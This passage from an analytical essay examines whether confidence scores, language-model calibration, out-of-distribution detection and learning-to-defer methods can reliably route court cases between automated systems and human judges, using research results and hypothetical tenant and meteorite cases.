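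Monte Carlo dropout requires much more computing but gave better rankings on all three tasks, with BALD slightly ahead. The results for two sizes of the LexLM model, on the task with allegations supplied and under ordinary training, show how much the choice of score matters. F1 measures accuracy out of 100, balancing missed violations against false ones. Refinement measures how often a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

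| Model | F1 | Refinement, highest probability | Refinement, BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexLM-base | 56.1 | 0.134 | 0.078 |
| LexLM-large | 59.0 | 0.162 | 0.075 |

The larger model predicted outcomes better, but when its highest probability served as the confidence score, it was worse at ranking its wrong answers below its right ones. Dropout removed the difference. T.Y.S.S and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be overconfident, though the pattern held only on the two harder tasks. Their measures all assess ranking, so "overconfident" here means that the model gives wrong answers high confidence relative to right ones. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and chat-style systems can express confidence in other ways.

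Changing how the model is trained helped less clearly. One method penalises the model for being more confident about a harder case than an easier one. The team recommends it because it improved the average results, but the detailed scores are mixed. For example, when LexLM-large predicted violations without the allegations, and its highest probability was used as the score, refinement worsened from 0.186 to 0.208. Training the model directly to reduce ECE hurt both accuracy and ranking on average. Gambler's loss, which adds "abstain" as an answer the model can learn to choose, kept accuracy about the same but made the ranking worse.

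### Do models find the cases that divide judges?

A router might be useful even with imperfect probabilities if its confidence was lower in the cases that judges find difficult. Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Through the Lens of Split Vote* by collecting judges' votes at the European Court of Human Rights. Their data had 17,604 pairs, each matching a case with an article that the applicant said a state had violated. The judges split on only about 7% of the pairs, often with a single dissenter.

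The model did much worse on split votes than on unanimous ones, with an F1 score of 53.7 compared with 69.3. Its expected calibration error was also higher, at about 30 percentage points compared with 23. Temperature scaling cut the calibration errors to 8 and 3 points, so the confidence scores were still less reliable on split votes.

The researchers also measured difficulty by comparing the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome when it had the facts of the case and when it didn't. Cases with split votes were harder on this measure too. But the calculation requires the actual outcome, so a router couldn't use it on a new case. Among cases with split votes, the measure was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided (a correlation of −0.07). Training the model on the share of judges who voted each way, instead of on the result alone, barely brought its probabilities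 closer to the votes.

Xu and colleagues' most interesting result for finding doctrinal change concerns "key cases", which the Court selects each year and which often raise complex or new legal issues. They expected more disagreement in these cases but found slightly less. Legal experts suggested this is because the Court chooses key cases after deciding them and prefers to promote judgments its members agree on. A perfect detector of split votes could therefore miss many important cases. It would have missed *Brown*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously.

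### Reliability for different groups

A confidence score can work well on average but badly for some litigants. In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury (2025) looked for such differences in data from the European Court of Human Rights and the top courts of the United States, Switzerland and China.

At the European Court, refinement (lower is better) was 0.10 in complaints against central and eastern European states and 0.28 in complaints against other states. It was 0.09 for applicants between 35 and 65 and 0.26 for younger applicants. The difference between men (0.10) and women (0.13) was small. In Switzerland, refinement was worst in public law (0.33), which covers disputes between people and the state, and best in civil law (0.18). A router that used one threshold for everybody would probably catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes in some of these groups than in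 others.

T.Y.S.S and Chowdhury also report that models are often overconfident about the groups best represented in the training data. This finding is doubtful because it is based on the area under the risk–coverage curve, which seems to grow with the size of the group in their results. In the Chinese data, the area is 1,887 for men, who make up 92% of the training cases, and 151 for women. Error rates and coverage both run from 0 to 100%, so a properly scaled average couldn't be that large. The two groups are nearly equal on refinement, at 0.31 for men and 0.30 for women.

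Their more useful result is that several fairness methods, which aim to make a model equally accurate across groups, narrowed the gap in accuracy but widened the gap in reliability. A court that checked only accuracy could miss the wider reliability gap. Including equal numbers from each group in every training batch worked fairly well on the European data, but no technique worked everywhere.

### Facts written after the outcome

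Nearly all these studies share a flaw in their data. The "facts" given to the model usually come from the published judgment, which courts often finalise after deciding who has won. The writer may leave out details that no longer matter or describe the losing side's evidence less favourably.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a 2023 survey by Medvedeva and McBride, which found that only 12 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions actually predicted them. Most of the others classified judgments that already contained clues to the result.

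*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much phrases that reveal the outcome help a model predict it, using 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal judgments. The best simple model in the study used 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model picked out 200 of these, such as "claimant failed to", as likely to reveal the outcome. A model using only those 200 phrases had an F1 score of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for the full model and about 51 for legal experts who had the same summaries.

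But when the team removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, the score fell only to 61.6, so the model had used the clues but didn't depend on them. The list of phrases was also rough. A law professor agreed with the language model on only 53% of a small sample, and the list included "unauthorised deduction from", which sounds more like a type of wage claim than a clue. Subtler clues may also have remained, because the rest of the text still came from the judgments.

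For a router, unreliable confidence scores may matter more than lower accuracy. The router has to work on the parties' filings, before anyone has arranged the facts to fit a result. A hard case can look easy in the judgment because the judge has explained why one side had to win. Confidence scores that look well calibrated on judgments could therefore be much too high on filings. Watson and colleagues note that accuracy fell in earlier work that used the European Court's pre-judgment documents, though those documents may also have lacked relevant information. Courts hold the filings, so they could test the confidence scores on them before automating anything.

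### When the confident answer is correct

All these methods still define an error as a departure from what courts decide, and cleaner data would not solve that problem. For the tenant whose case should end the broken-stair rule, the model's 97% probability is accurate about present law. If an error is given a weight of 10 and a referral to a judge a weight of 1, Chow's rule therefore leaves the case with the machine.

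If an error is weighted 50 times as heavily as a referral to a judge, the system abstains whenever the chance of error exceeds 2%. This tenant's case then reaches a judge, but so does every other broken-stair case.

Selective prediction can detect a legal change that is already under way. If judges dislike the rule and have begun to find ways around it, more tenants win, and the model's confidence might fall from 97% to 80% after retraining. The cases would then start going to judges. But judges must still be hearing enough of these disputes for the new results to show up in the training data.

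## Do language models know how sure to be about a legal question?

A router can directly use the score that a classifier produces for each outcome, but a language model produces text, so a court that relied on one would need a way to measure its confidence. Engineers have four main methods for this, and they measure different things.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the model is asked whether the broken-stair tenant wins, yes or no, it might give "no" a probability of 0.97. That is the chance that the model writes "no" at that point, and it depends on the phrasing of the question as well as on the law. The probability is also of little use when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then.

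The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage. But the model generates this number as text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

Engineers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer. This measures stability, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. They can also reword the question or ask a different model, and see whether the answer changes. However, the grammar of a rewording may change a model's answer even when the law is clear, and agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are right if both learned from the same texts.

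### Stated percentages

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models six sets of questions and had them give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. The questions closest to law were logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The models were overconfident on these and got 58.6% right, but the puzzles require no legal knowledge, so this is weak evidence about court cases.

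If a model's stated confidence is 92% on a group of hard cases but only 75% of its answers are right, a court that applies Chow's rule with a 10% limit will leave all of those cases with the machine. This overconfidence matters less if the court only ranks cases by confidence, because in the study confidence generally fell along with accuracy. But on one task, four of the models gave only rounded figures, and a router can't rank cases that share a figure.

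It's unclear whether longer reasoning improves calibration. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close. Step-by-step reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and were close 54.2% of the time, while ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and were close 52.8% of the time. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which used 300 questions from a prediction market, found the worst calibration in a version of GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Its expected calibration error was 0.395, compared with 0.120 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also cites a study in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. A court would have to test the model it planned to use and retest it after every upgrade.

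Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if a user had written it improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. A router could do the same with a machine's draft decision, using one extra query per case.

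### Rewording the question

In 2024, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a question like this assumes there is one correct answer. A system that decides which cases go to a human judge has to determine whether there is one.

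In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such answers are. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which depended on the meaning of an ordinary word, and worded the question in nine ways. One wording asked whether the policyholder was covered, and another asked whether he was *not* covered. Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement or to choose between two options. About 1,300 Americans had already judged the same disputes.

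Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings. That figure overstates the problem, because the models included some tiny ones and one wording was a double negative ("do you disagree" that the policyholder is "not covered") that people find difficult too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. But wording also affected the larger models. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed that the policyholder was "not covered" instead of "covered", the share of disputes in which it found coverage changed by 46 percentage points. A litigant who could influence how the question was worded could therefore affect the verdict.

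The study also shows why one threshold on token probabilities won't work for every model. GPT-4's probabilities ran from 0 to 1, while those of a small Mistral model stayed between 0.21 and 0.59. A threshold of 0.9 would send all of the Mistral model's cases to a judge, even the easy ones.

A router would benefit most if the probabilities showed where people disagree. GPT-4 did this moderately well. With the prompt wording that worked best, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people found coverage. But it also made some confident mistakes. In one dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of *water* from an internal source. GPT-4 rated "covered" 85 percentage points more probable than "not covered", but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

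Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, so current systems may answer more consistently when a question is reworded. A court could easily test this by automating the rewording.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They used a language model to condense each case into the facts and the best argument for each side, with the names changed because models had almost certainly seen the original opinions. They then asked three leading models of the time who should win, repeating each question 20 times with the randomness setting at zero.

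| Model | Questions on which the verdict changed between runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, changed its verdict on 14 of the 50 questions it received. The researchers compare such inconsistency to a Virginia judge who lost his job after settling a custody dispute with a coin toss.

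For a router, I'd-rather-not-decide behaviour would actually be welcome here, because every one of these cases had divided human judges.

Claude 3.5, the most stable model, gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions. Given how often it agreed with the court overall, it can have agreed on at most 59% of those 447, so giving the same verdict every time was hardly better evidence of the court's decision than a coin toss. Low agreement is unsurprising because the summaries presented both sides as equally strong, but a useful measure of confidence should then have been low too.

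When a verdict did change, the case often involved a real legal choice. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, only different weightings of the same arguments. Similarly, *Caveat Lector* (2024) notes that if a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of the conflicting answers may be viable. Disagreement between runs can therefore serve the same purpose as Gardner's tests, by showing that both sides have a respectable argument.

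The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the correlations between the models' stability ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so instability depended more on the model than on the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the instability may come partly from tiny rounding differences between the computers that run the model.

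Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Pairs of models agreed with each other 70–79% of the time, far more often than any model agreed with the court. The researchers suggest that similar training, or a slant in the summaries, could explain this. In either case, a router that counted three matching answers as three independent opinions would overestimate the chance that they were right.

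### What has improved since 2024

*Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early study of legal questions, reported that models often gave plausible answers to questions with false premises and could not always predict when they would invent law.

Language models' answers have become much better since then. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 contract-law questions, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). The professors also flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' answers (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*). On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on 1 October 2026, with 88.56% accuracy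 (Vals AI, *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*).

These results measure the quality of answers, but deciding which cases to send to a human judge requires knowing which answers are bad. An accuracy of 88.56% means about one answer in nine is wrong, and the score is the same whether the model's confidence in those answers was low or high.

Newer models are also tested on questions that have no established correct answer. A Duke University team compared how chatbots and people judge what is "reasonable", a standard used in much of contract and accident law. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

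### Rule-following machines and human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave language models problems that other researchers had earlier given to human judges. In the first experiment, GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision followed precedent and whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The 31 US federal judges who had taken the same test had shown the opposite pattern, while law students had behaved much like the model.

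*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes researchers' attempts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even told it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

In their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, the question was which jurisdiction's law applied to a car accident that hurt a passenger getting a lift from a friend. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a looser standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for 61 federal judges.

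Some of the judges' other 48% was error, since judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner. But a standard gives judges some discretion, so a departure from the expected result isn't always a mistake. Posner is wary of the model's perfect record. He asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Law students, like the model, apply rules rigidly.

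### Confidence where a judge would hesitate

Suppose a model of this kind decides the case of the broken-stair tenant, who is elderly, badly hurt and poor. None of that changes the rule, so the tenant loses in all 20 runs. The tenant also loses when the question is reworded and when a second model with the same tendencies decides the case. All the measures indicate high confidence, though the case might have made a human judge stop and wonder about the rule.

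In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a focus-group study of 12 British judges by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, one judge described the skill of noticing when "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going". A system that decides which cases to send to a human judge would need some signal that this is happening, and a model that applies the rule without difficulty doesn't produce one.

Larger studies suggest this steadiness is common. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three models with laypeople, lawyers and judges in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models varied far less than the humans. They largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, a slightly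 more encouraging result than Posner and Saran's.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. That helps defendants who would otherwise get an unusually harsh judge. It doesn't help if the average sentence is itself too harsh, and the lack of variation removes one sign that it may be wrong.

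There is also research, cited by Solovey and colleagues, suggesting that chatbots do waver between the letter of the law and its spirit in hard cases, as people do. Arbel (2026), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, finds that models depart from legal doctrine in several of the same ways as laypeople, such as judging carelessness more by what others normally do than by weighing costs against benefits.

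These findings may be compatible with the formalist ones. A model is trained on both judicial opinions and ordinary people's complaints about them, and the instructions probably have a large effect on which it imitates. If so, how much hesitation a router can detect depends partly on how officials phrase the task.

A router could use this by querying the model twice about each case, telling it once to apply the law and once to do justice, and escalating the case if the answers differed. This might well catch the broken-stair tenant, whom a confidence threshold misses. But it would also catch many other people with sad stories who lose under a good rule, so judges might receive more cases than they could handle. It would also work only for injustices the model can recognise from the file.

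### Leaning on the model in hard cases

Escalation relies on the judge who receives a hard case thinking about it independently. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, suspect that judges may turn to language models most in hard cases, when the tools are more likely to fail. Newsom, for instance, consulted ChatGPT only after spending hours on the trampoline question and finding the dictionaries unhelpful.

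This is a hypothesis, and a few judges who wrote openly about their experiments are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible. A chat window normally shows one fluent answer and hides the others the model could have given. Nielsen and colleagues cite research showing that even an arbitrary number can shift a judge's sentence towards that number, and they recommend interfaces that display several responses side by side. In a later case, about whether threatening someone with a gun "physically restrained" them, Newsom collected multiple answers from multiple models.

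If the judge asks the same model that the router flagged as unreliable, the case has gone to a human in name only. Posner said of close cases in his lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A court could protect the judge's independence by sending the file without the machine's draft or confidence score. The judge would then have to start from scratch, which would make each escalation more expensive and give the court a reason to allow fewer.

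## Does an unusual case file mean an unusual legal question?

A confidence score describes the machine's answer. Engineers can also compare the case file with the files in the training data and send it to a judge if it is too different. This method, called out-of-distribution detection, works well for a case like that of the tenant who fell on the houseboat gangway.

Ruggieri and Pugnana call this novelty rejection, and distinguish it from abstaining on cases close to the line between two outcomes. One of their examples is a medical model that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* gives the example of an insurer that sends unusual claims, such as those from natural disasters, to specialist adjusters. In both examples, the unusual facts are a good reason to involve a person, but it is less clear that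 unusual facts are a good sign of an unusual legal question.

### From a case file to a score

An encoder, usually a language model, first turns the file's text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Texts with similar content get similar vectors. The software then calculates a score for how unfamiliar the file is and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar files fall below it, which sends the other 5% to a judge unnecessarily.

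Four scores are common. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence score that a simple router already uses:

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(y = k | x)

Here x is the file and k runs over the possible outcomes. A low value counts as a sign that the file is unfamiliar. The value falls when the classifier is uncertain which known outcome applies, so this test misses an unfamiliar file that the classifier assigns to one outcome with high confidence.

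The Mahalanobis score uses the vector, z, instead of the outcome:

M(x) = min꜀ (z − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ꜀)

For each category c of past cases, μ꜀ is the average vector, and Σ describes how widely the cases spread around their averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest average, adjusted so that differences count for less in directions where past cases vary a lot.

Nearest-neighbour distance drops the averages and measures how far the file is from the k-th most similar past case, z₍ₖ₎:

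N(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

A few earlier houseboat cases could make a new houseboat case look familiar on this score, even if they were all far from the average housing case.

Finally, a language model trained on past files can measure how predictable the new text is. For a text of T tokens, its perplexity is:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on everything in the text, including names, spelling and style.

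### A meteorite and an eviction

Suppose a court hears only sales disputes and evictions, and its encoder produces two numbers per file. Past sales disputes average (2, 8) and past evictions average (8, 2). In both groups, the first number has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 2, and the two vary independently. A file's Mahalanobis score for a group is the squared difference between its first number and the group's average, plus a quarter of the squared difference for the second number. If the numbers follow a bell curve, about 95% of each group scores below 6, so the court uses 6 as its threshold.

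A collector pays for a 12-kilogram meteorite and receives one that weighs 9 kilograms. The legal question is routine, because the law has long given buyers a remedy when goods don't match their description. But the file is full of mineralogy, and its vector is (5, 14). Its score is 3² + 6²/4 = 18, so the case goes to a judge.

In the other case, a tenant stopped paying rent because her heating was broken all winter. Under this court's precedents, tenants owe rent whatever the condition of the home, and hundreds have lost on the same facts. Her lawyer spends two pages asking the court to abandon the rule, and the other forty pages are a lease, a rent ledger and a notice to leave. The file's vector is (8.5, 3) and its score is 0.5² + 1²/4 = 0.5, so the case stays with the automated decision-maker.

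The remaining scores might look like this:

| Score | Flag the file if | Meteorite | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | below 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mahalanobis | above 6 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | above 1 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Perplexity | above 25 | 38 | 11 |

Three of the four scores flag the meteorite case for a judge, although it leaves a judge little to do, and none flags the tenant's eviction case. The court could lower its Mahalanobis threshold enough to flag the tenant's file, but about 78% of ordinary evictions would then go to judges too, because their files are further from the average than hers.

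I chose these numbers to make the problem visible, and a real encoder might give the lawyer's two pages more weight.

 Experiments on real text give a better idea of what these scores detect.

### New settings and new categories

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, distinguish two ways a text can be unfamiliar. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the features that determine the right label stay much the same, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is given restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, those features change, usually because the text belongs to a category that was not in the classifier's training data.

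The team compared perplexity with maximum softmax probability on 14 pairs of datasets. They scored each detector by AUROC, the percent chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar text as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50, and a perfect detector scores 100. The last row below comes from a separate set of harder tests.

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Maximum softmax probability |
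|---|---|---|---|
| Five common news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four kinds of Wikipedia entry | Ten other kinds | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer film reviews | The same kind of review, edited to reverse its opinion | 53.5 | 63.7 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and maximum softmax probability did better on both semantic shifts. A court that expected both kinds of shift would therefore need more than one score.

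Perplexity was almost perfect at spotting the business reviews, but the classifier labelled them slightly more accurately than the film reviews (94.4% correct, compared with 93.8%). The meteorite case is similar, since the subject is strange but the old rule still gives the right answer. *Caveat Lector* points out that each area of law has its own terminology and standard expressions, so a perplexity score might also flag a routine shipping dispute in a court that mostly hears housing cases.

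The edited film reviews are more like the eviction case. Annotators changed as few words as possible to turn a good review into a bad one, or the reverse, and both scores did little better than guessing. Perplexity also did far worse than guessing on some repetitive texts, with an AUROC of 4.5 in one test, because language models predict repetition easily. Court files often quote the same clause in the lease, the letters and the pleadings, which could make an unusual file look familiar.

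These were small models, first released in 2019. A larger classifier did much better on a background shift but hardly any better on the news topics. More recently, *Beyond the Known* reports that most methods are still overconfident about texts from unknown categories. Even a perfect detector of new categories would miss the tenant who wants the rent rule abandoned, because "tenant wins" is a category the classifier already has.

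### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring formulas won't solve the problem. A classifier learns features that separate its own categories, and those features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then received pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7, barely better than guessing, because nothing in the training had required the network to tell cats from dogs.

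A classifier that predicts evictions would have the same weakness. It would learn to use arrears and notice dates because they help predict who wins. If every earlier challenge to the rent rule failed, detecting such a challenge never improved a prediction, so training did not favor learning to represent it.

Li and colleagues found similar failures with text. They took a model that was 96.3% accurate at judging how one sentence relates to another, and set a threshold that let 95% of familiar examples pass. More than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets passed too.

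One common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train several models and check where they disagree. But as the models train on more familiar data, they also agree more about unfamiliar inputs, so disagreement becomes a weaker signal. This is a problem for courts because they have the most data on routine disputes, where a bad rule does the most damage.

Another remedy is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A court that trained a detector on its past unusual cases would probably catch more unusual cases of the same sort.

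Perplexity doesn't depend on a classifier's categories, but it has a different flaw. A low probability under the familiar data doesn't show that a file is more likely to have come from somewhere else. That depends on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x | familiar)

A tenant's badly spelled letter is improbable among past files, but it may be just as improbable among cases that challenge the law. To calculate the ratio of these two probabilities, the court would need to know what cases that challenge the law look like.

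Most of this evidence comes from images, and a court could use a general-purpose text encoder instead of the features its outcome classifier learned. Li and colleagues accept that broad pre-training usually helps, although some error remained even in the largest model they tested. A good encoder might therefore detect the houseboat reliably, but it would still place the eviction near other evictions because most of its file is the same as theirs.

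### When detection is impossible to learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied detectors that train only on familiar examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, they proved that if familiar and unfamiliar examples overlap, then under fairly mild conditions such a detector can't get close to the lowest possible error, even as its training data grows.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that files challenging the rent rule have exactly the same vectors as routine evictions. If one file in 1,000 is a challenge, the best policy is to pass every file, which gives an error rate of 0.1%. If 900 in 1,000 are challenges, the best policy is to flag every file, which gives an error rate of 10%. The training data contains only routine files, so we can't use it to choose between these policies, and adding more of it doesn't help.

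Detection can fail even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found similar limits when the detector only has to rank files by how unfamiliar they are. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection can be impossible for detectors of any complexity. However much data a court has, its past files leave gaps, and the data alone can't show whether a new file in one of those gaps is familiar.

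Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates all the unfamiliar examples from the familiar ones, because anything close enough to a past file must then be familiar. They think practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data is well separated in this way. The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a useful detector for a particular court. But unlike the meteorite, which is far from past sales disputes, the eviction is in the middle of the past evictions, where the theory gives least reason to expect a detector to work.

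### Charges for innocent people

Researchers seem to have published very little on out-of-distribution detection for court cases. The closest work, *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), studied language models that predict criminal charges in China. The public datasets used to train them contained only guilty verdicts, so the models had no category for innocence and gave everyone a charge. One model charged a man with illegal logging for felling 3 cubic metres of timber, although the offence requires at least 10. It also charged a child under 16 with theft, despite the age limit for criminal responsibility.

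To test this more widely, the team rewrote half the cases in three datasets so that the defendant was innocent, and had people check the rewritten cases. Even the best existing legal models had an F1 score below 30 out of 100.

This suggests how distance scores could fail, though it didn't test them. Changing 10 cubic metres to 3 reverses the verdict but leaves nearly all of the text unchanged. Zhang and colleagues got better results by having a model consider three questions separately: whether the conduct fits the definition of the crime, whether self-defence or necessity justified it, and whether the defendant was legally responsible. That works because criminal law sets out the main ways to be innocent in advance. There is no comparable list of reasons for overruling a precedent.

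### Do important decisions use unusual language?

Some research does connect unusual language with important ideas. *Follow the Leader* (2019) found that legal opinions that were early to use words in new ways tended to be landmarks, such as prominent Supreme Court rulings. Outside law, Zhang and Evans (2025) propose perplexity as a measure of how surprising a piece of science is.

But a judge writes an opinion after deciding to change the law, and the opinion has to explain the change, whereas the tenant's lease and rent ledger don't have to explain anything of the kind. Important new ideas are also hard to recognise when they first appear. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a project that used a language model to look for prescient ideas in 4.2 million court decisions, among other texts. One of the researchers, Vicinanza, says that "novelty isn't enough", since gibberish is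 novel too, and that an idea is prescient only if it later becomes common. A router has to assign a case on the day it arrives, before anyone can see whether an idea in it will become common.

### Comparing arguments instead of facts

One could object that the toy court's vector should describe legal issues and arguments instead of facts. The meteorite case would then look ordinary and the eviction case would stand out. A language model could read each file and record which rule it involves, what each side wants, and whether anyone asks the court to depart from precedent.

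In *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification*, Santosh, Ichim and Grabmair (2023) gave a model the facts of a case and the text of the relevant article of the European Convention on Human Rights. It predicted outcomes better than a model that saw only the facts, and it could also be tested on articles that were absent from its training. But the text of an article stays the same when a court reinterprets it, so a router would also need the arguments.

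Suppose the toy court adds a third number to each eviction file, which is 1 if the tenant asks the court to abandon the rent rule and 0 otherwise. If 1% of past tenants asked for this, and the request is unrelated to the other two numbers, making the request adds 99 to the Mahalanobis score and the case goes to a judge. If 20% of past tenants asked, it adds only 4. The total is then 4.5, below the threshold, so the case stays with the machine. The challenge looks less novel as more tenants make it, even though more challenges may be a sign that the rule needs to be reconsidered.

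The court also has to choose what to encode. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful dimensions of the vector improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best dimensions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image could be worse for another. If the court knows it is looking for requests to overrule, it can search for them directly without measuring distance, although it would then have to deal with the hopeless requests too.

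A fixed list of legal issues, such as the themes used by Brazil's Victor system, has no entry for a new issue. Free-text descriptions can describe a new issue, but similar wording is again a problem. "Must a tenant pay rent for an unheated flat?" and "Should a tenant have to pay rent for an unheated flat?" differ by only a few words, but the first is about applying the existing rule, while the second is about whether the rule is right.

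The argument also has to be in the file. A tenant without a lawyer may write only that the heating was broken and she stopped paying rent. A language model could draft the missing argument for her, but it could do the same for every tenant who loses under the rule. The router would still have to identify which arguments deserve a judge's attention.

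## How should a system choose between its own answer and a human's?

A router that relies on confidence or novelty scores sends a case to a judge because the machine may be wrong or the case is unfamiliar, whether or not the judge would do better. Learning-to-defer methods compare the machine's expected error with the judge's and assign the case to whichever is likely to err less.

The idea that a system should compare its own likely accuracy with the human's comes from *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). One of the paper's examples is a program that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. If it abstained whenever it was unsure, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's answer. The same applies to a judge who is inaccurate or biased about some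 group of defendants.

Madras and colleagues also proved that abstaining when confidence is low is a special case of their method. If the human's expected loss is the same in every case, comparing it with the machine's loss amounts to applying a fixed penalty for each referral, as Chow's rule does.

### The rule and how to train it

Let x be a case file, y the correct outcome, h(x) the machine's answer and m the judge's answer. The router's choice, r(x), is 1 if the case goes to the judge and 0 if it doesn't, and c is the cost of a review. The joint loss of the whole system is the average over all cases of:

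(1 − r(x)) × [1 if h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × ([1 if m ≠ y] + c)

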